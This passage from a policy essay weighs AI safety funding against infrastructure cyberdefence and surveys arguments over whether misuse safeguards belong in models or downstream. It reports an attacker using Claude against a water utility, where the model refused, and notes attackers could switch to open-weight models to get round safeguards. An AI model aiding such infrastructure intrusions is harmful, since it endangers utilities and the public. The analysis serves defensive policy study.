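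The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes AI that detects unusual network activity, classifies malicious software and rewrites vulnerable old code in a more secure form. Rewriting code could be especially valuable for industrial equipment, if someone still has the code and can test the new version.

However, the Singapore document covers only technical research, and many utilities' main problems are money, staff and ageing equipment. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and report that contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities. Putting infrastructure on the agenda may attract researchers to unsolved problems, such as installing a patch without stopping a plant, but it doesn't pay for solutions that engineers already know.

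### Where the money has gone

Grants are better evidence of priorities than agendas are, because a funder with a fixed budget has to choose. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that the institute's first round of alignment grants went to researchers in eight countries. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and other governments' institutes contributed.

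The AI Security Institute also funds work on resilience. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, it announced 20 grants for protecting infrastructure and other systems where organisations are introducing AI. In 2025 the UK government opened a separate fund covering several subjects, including the failure of critical systems and the misuse of AI.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, has made cyber defence part of an AI safety programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, asks teams to build software with mathematical proofs of its security. This software could include the systems that guard the edge of an infrastructure operator's network. In the United States, NIST is funding two AI centres, one of which is meant to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks, according to Granted AI's *AI Grants for Cybersecurity Research*.

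| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, alignment grants, 2026 | £27 million for 60 projects | Alignment |
| UK AI Security Institute, systemic safety grants | Up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects | Resilience of infrastructure and other systems to AI risks |
| UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund, 2025 | £5 million, up to £200,000 per project | Several subjects, including critical systems and misuse |
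| ARIA, cybersecurity call, 2026 | £20 million | Software with proofs of security |
| NIST, two AI centres, December 2025 | $20 million between them | Manufacturing, and cyber defence of infrastructure |

These figures are not a sign that security work has crowded out alignment work at the British institute. Its 20 systemic safety grants could have cost at most £4 million, less than a sixth of the value of the first round of alignment grants. The comparison leaves out the institute's own staff, who do much of its cyber research.

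ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme did move money between the two kinds of work. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop machine learning for AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists that part as cancelled in a "strategic pivot". In May 2026 the agency turned the programme toward mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity. The programme's description, *Safeguarded AI*, presents this change as a response to the rapid advance of frontier AI. The cybersecurity call is about a third of the programme's £59 million, the total given in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

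The order of events makes it less clear that cybersecurity took the money from AI safety. The programme's director discussed the decision to abandon the £18 million award in an interview that ARIA (2025) published on November 28, 2025, six months before the cybersecurity call. The director wanted to develop broader tools for mathematical assurance, covering software, hardware and groups of AI agents. ARIA had therefore given up one approach to safe AI before it chose cybersecurity as the place to test another. The tools might still be useful for both AI safety and cybersecurity.

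### Leaving defence to the defenders

Some researchers would rather divide the labour. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), argue that defences against misuse should mainly be downstream of the model, where attackers use its output.

They argue that a model may lack the information needed to recognize a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, because the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email filters and lists of dangerous websites are better placed to stop the attack, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

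The same problem arises at a water plant. A program that reads a controller's settings could help an engineer monitor the pumps or help a hacker plan how to stop them. The hackers described in the August 2026 warning disguised their scripts as monitoring tools. A utility that blocks unknown computers from its controllers doesn't have to work out who wrote the program or why.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues for strengthening existing programmes for finding flaws rather than restricting AI at its source. It also calls for funding more research on what happens after a model's release, especially on how attackers actually use AI, about which Narayanan and Kapoor found little evidence. They think hardening infrastructure would also protect against misaligned AI, although they consider a catastrophe from misalignment speculative.

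Model testers would still have a role under this division. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to warn defenders early about what attackers will soon be able to do, since almost any useful model can be misused. The two prefer outside testers because a developer has little reason to build the most powerful attack it can and then find that it cannot prevent that attack. A government institute that shares its results with infrastructure agencies would be well suited to this work.

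*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the 2024 essay, accepts that many defences belong outside the model but objects to making this a general rule. Some measures work best in the model and others in the setting where people use it, so each has to be judged separately. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think model training can deter casual attackers, and that a company running a model can check an account's request history for signs of misuse.

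AI agents have also weakened the argument about context. A model asked for one email has very little information, but an agent exploring a network may see most of an attack. In Monterrey, Claude identified a server as a route to a water utility's industrial systems, which was enough information for it to refuse. The attacker had no experience with such systems, so a refusal might have ended that part of the intrusion. But a more capable attacker could switch to an open-weight model. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* describes safeguards on hosted models as modestly effective, but describes stopping sophisticated users from misusing AI as impractical.

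### Adapting society to advanced AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend many of the same defences but treat them as part of managing advanced AI. They distinguish between changing which AI capabilities exist and who gets them, and adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. They compare the two to cutting emissions and building flood defences, which are separate jobs with a common purpose in climate policy. The OECD estimated that adaptation received 27% of climate finance.

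They expect controls on models to become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. They cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to supervise very small organisations, and perhaps individuals.

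Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and use terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure as one example. Avoidance makes an attack harder to attempt or more likely to bring punishment, for instance through international agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, by finding and patching flaws or sharing information about intruders. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds, through compensation, backup power for hospitals or drills for restarting the grid.

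The three can be put into a simple formula. If attackers make *n* attempts, a share *s* of them succeed, and each success does damage *d* on average, the total harm is

H = n × s × d

Halving *n*, *s* or *d* halves the harm, and halving all three cuts it to an eighth. This is a reason to fund several measures even if none is very effective alone. Safeguards on AI models mostly reduce *n* and *s*, while a utility's ability to run its pumps by hand reduces *d*. The two kinds of work therefore complement each other unless they compete for the same money or people.

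Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund adaptation to advanced AI. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against relabelling old dangers as AI risks. They would be glad if fear of AI finally led governments to deal with neglected weaknesses, but they think putting AI-specific measures first would be "highly counterproductive".

Treating a utility's repairs as adaptation to AI could attract funding from AI companies and from donors concerned about AI. But it could tempt the utility to buy an AI monitoring tool when changing a password would do more good. A funder could reduce that risk by paying for whatever lowers the expected harm most, including measures that don't involve AI.

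### What might be crowded out

The worry about bias has some basis in the British institute's choices. Bias is not one of the six areas in its research agenda, and the government excluded it in 2025. But the institute's original remit included both bias and cyberattacks, so covering one did not require dropping the other.

The worry that security work displaces alignment work is harder to assess. A strong case for displacement would require comparing an organisation's budget, staff or publications on alignment before and after it turned to security. It would also require an estimate of what the organisation would otherwise have done, since a growing budget can support more of both kinds of work. A list of grants cannot provide that estimate. The British institute's grants are some evidence against displacement and ARIA's cancelled award is some evidence for it, but neither shows what has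 happened across the field.

Conversely, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restricting AI companies can distract governments from resilience. A president can act alone against a few companies, but protecting thousands of hospitals and utilities requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Restrictions can therefore look attractive even if they delay the spread of a capability by only a few months.

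Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" rules on what companies may release. Their main evidence of a distraction from resilience is that the federal government has done little about it, which could have other causes. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The two policies conflict less if officials use that time to repair systems.

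Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, worry more about standards than budgets. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that treating AI as an arms race with China encourages governments to accept systems that ordinary safety engineering would reject. They focus mainly on military AI, but note that military and civilian standards influence each other.

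Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. He thought engineers should calculate risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly equal to the risks of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West say that no comparable public decision exists for AI, so AI companies and safety organisations have been setting their own limits.

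Khlaaf and Myers West also object to the way AI companies use established terms. In engineering, a "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI developers apply the term to general-purpose models without specifying the use or a numerical limit on the risk. An official who knows the older meaning might approve a system that has not met the older standard. They also point out that US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" while calling for "reliable power plants", although safety engineering helps make power plants reliable.

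This criticism applies strongly to a government that rushes an AI controller into a power plant for national security, but hardly to taking a water plant's existing controllers off the internet, which traditional engineers would support. Closer work with infrastructure engineers might raise AI safety's standards. The UK institute already studies autonomous AI with fault tree analysis, a method from older safety-critical industries that traces how smaller failures could combine into a serious one. But using the method to map risks is easier than proving that a model meets a limit on deaths, so the institute's tests do not fully answer Khlaaf and Myers West.

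### Tools that serve both sides

Research on defence can also help attackers, since the same model can find flaws for either side. Casper and colleagues report that new models abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A realistic simulated network built for testing could also be used to train a model to attack. The AI Security Institute withholds some of its methods because the work is sensitive.

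Keeping every such tool secret would have drawbacks too. Computer security specialists have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to make it fail. Kapoor and Narayanan note that fuzzers and similar tools were already better than unaided people at finding flaws years ago, and that anyone could download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because software makers had better access to their own code and could run the tools first. This precedent is less reassuring for small utilities because they lack that access.

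One response is to give approved defenders stronger models before everyone else. The UK institute is studying how to arrange this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have such programmes. Another is to develop tools that are more useful for defence than for attack, as ARIA hopes to do with mathematical proofs.

ARIA wants teams to specify how a program should behave and then prove that the code always behaves that way. If the proof holds, attackers won't find the kinds of flaw it rules out. The method has been too slow for most software. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI can search for proofs much faster, and a small, reliable program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

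In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models produced verified programs from specifications in 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Newer models can presumably do better. A proof shows only that software meets its specification, which may itself be flawed, so ARIA also plans to pay a separate team to attack the finished software.

Proofs about code also leave out much of what goes wrong at utilities. ARIA says this method doesn't address badly configured systems, deception of staff or compromised suppliers. It estimates that the attacks the method does address account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

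### Which side gains first

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought better automated tools for finding flaws tended to favour defenders, who can examine their own systems before anyone attacks. By 2026 they accepted that AI might upset the balance, as the first internet worms had done, and that power grids and hospitals were at real risk. Anthropic was also cautious when it announced Mythos Preview. Simmons, in *AI & Security*, quotes the company as saying that the side with the advantage in the short term "could be attackers" if developers release such models carelessly.

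Others disagreed about whether Mythos Preview favored attackers or defenders. Blank's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) argued in April that it tilted the odds toward attackers. *For the first time in 30 years, cybersecurity defenders might actually be winning*, by the security company Upwind, pointed out that Anthropic had reversed the usual order by giving the model to defenders first. But it added that researchers soon reproduced some of the model's discoveries with much smaller open-weight models.

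Both views can be right about different targets. Let *R* be the time defenders need to repair a flaw after finding it, and *H* the head start before attackers have an equally good tool. The system is then exposed for

E = max(0, R − H)

Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best models, depending on the ability. A browser maker that repairs a flaw in two weeks would finish before attackers caught up. A plant that needs a year to install a repair could be exposed for up to nine months. These examples assume that defenders have the better model from the start and that attackers cannot find the flaw without one. Many small utilities do not have such a model, and many of their weaknesses are already public.

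The head start may also be shorter for operational technology than early tests suggested. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* reported that Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company but stalled on its industrial network. The institute later found that the model could complete both. It also reports that the length of cyber tasks models can do alone has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased.

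The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that defenders have an early advantage in finding flaws and, at organisations that control their own software, in repairing them. The advantage appears much smaller for utilities, because most flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch in November, and patches take longer to reach industrial equipment.
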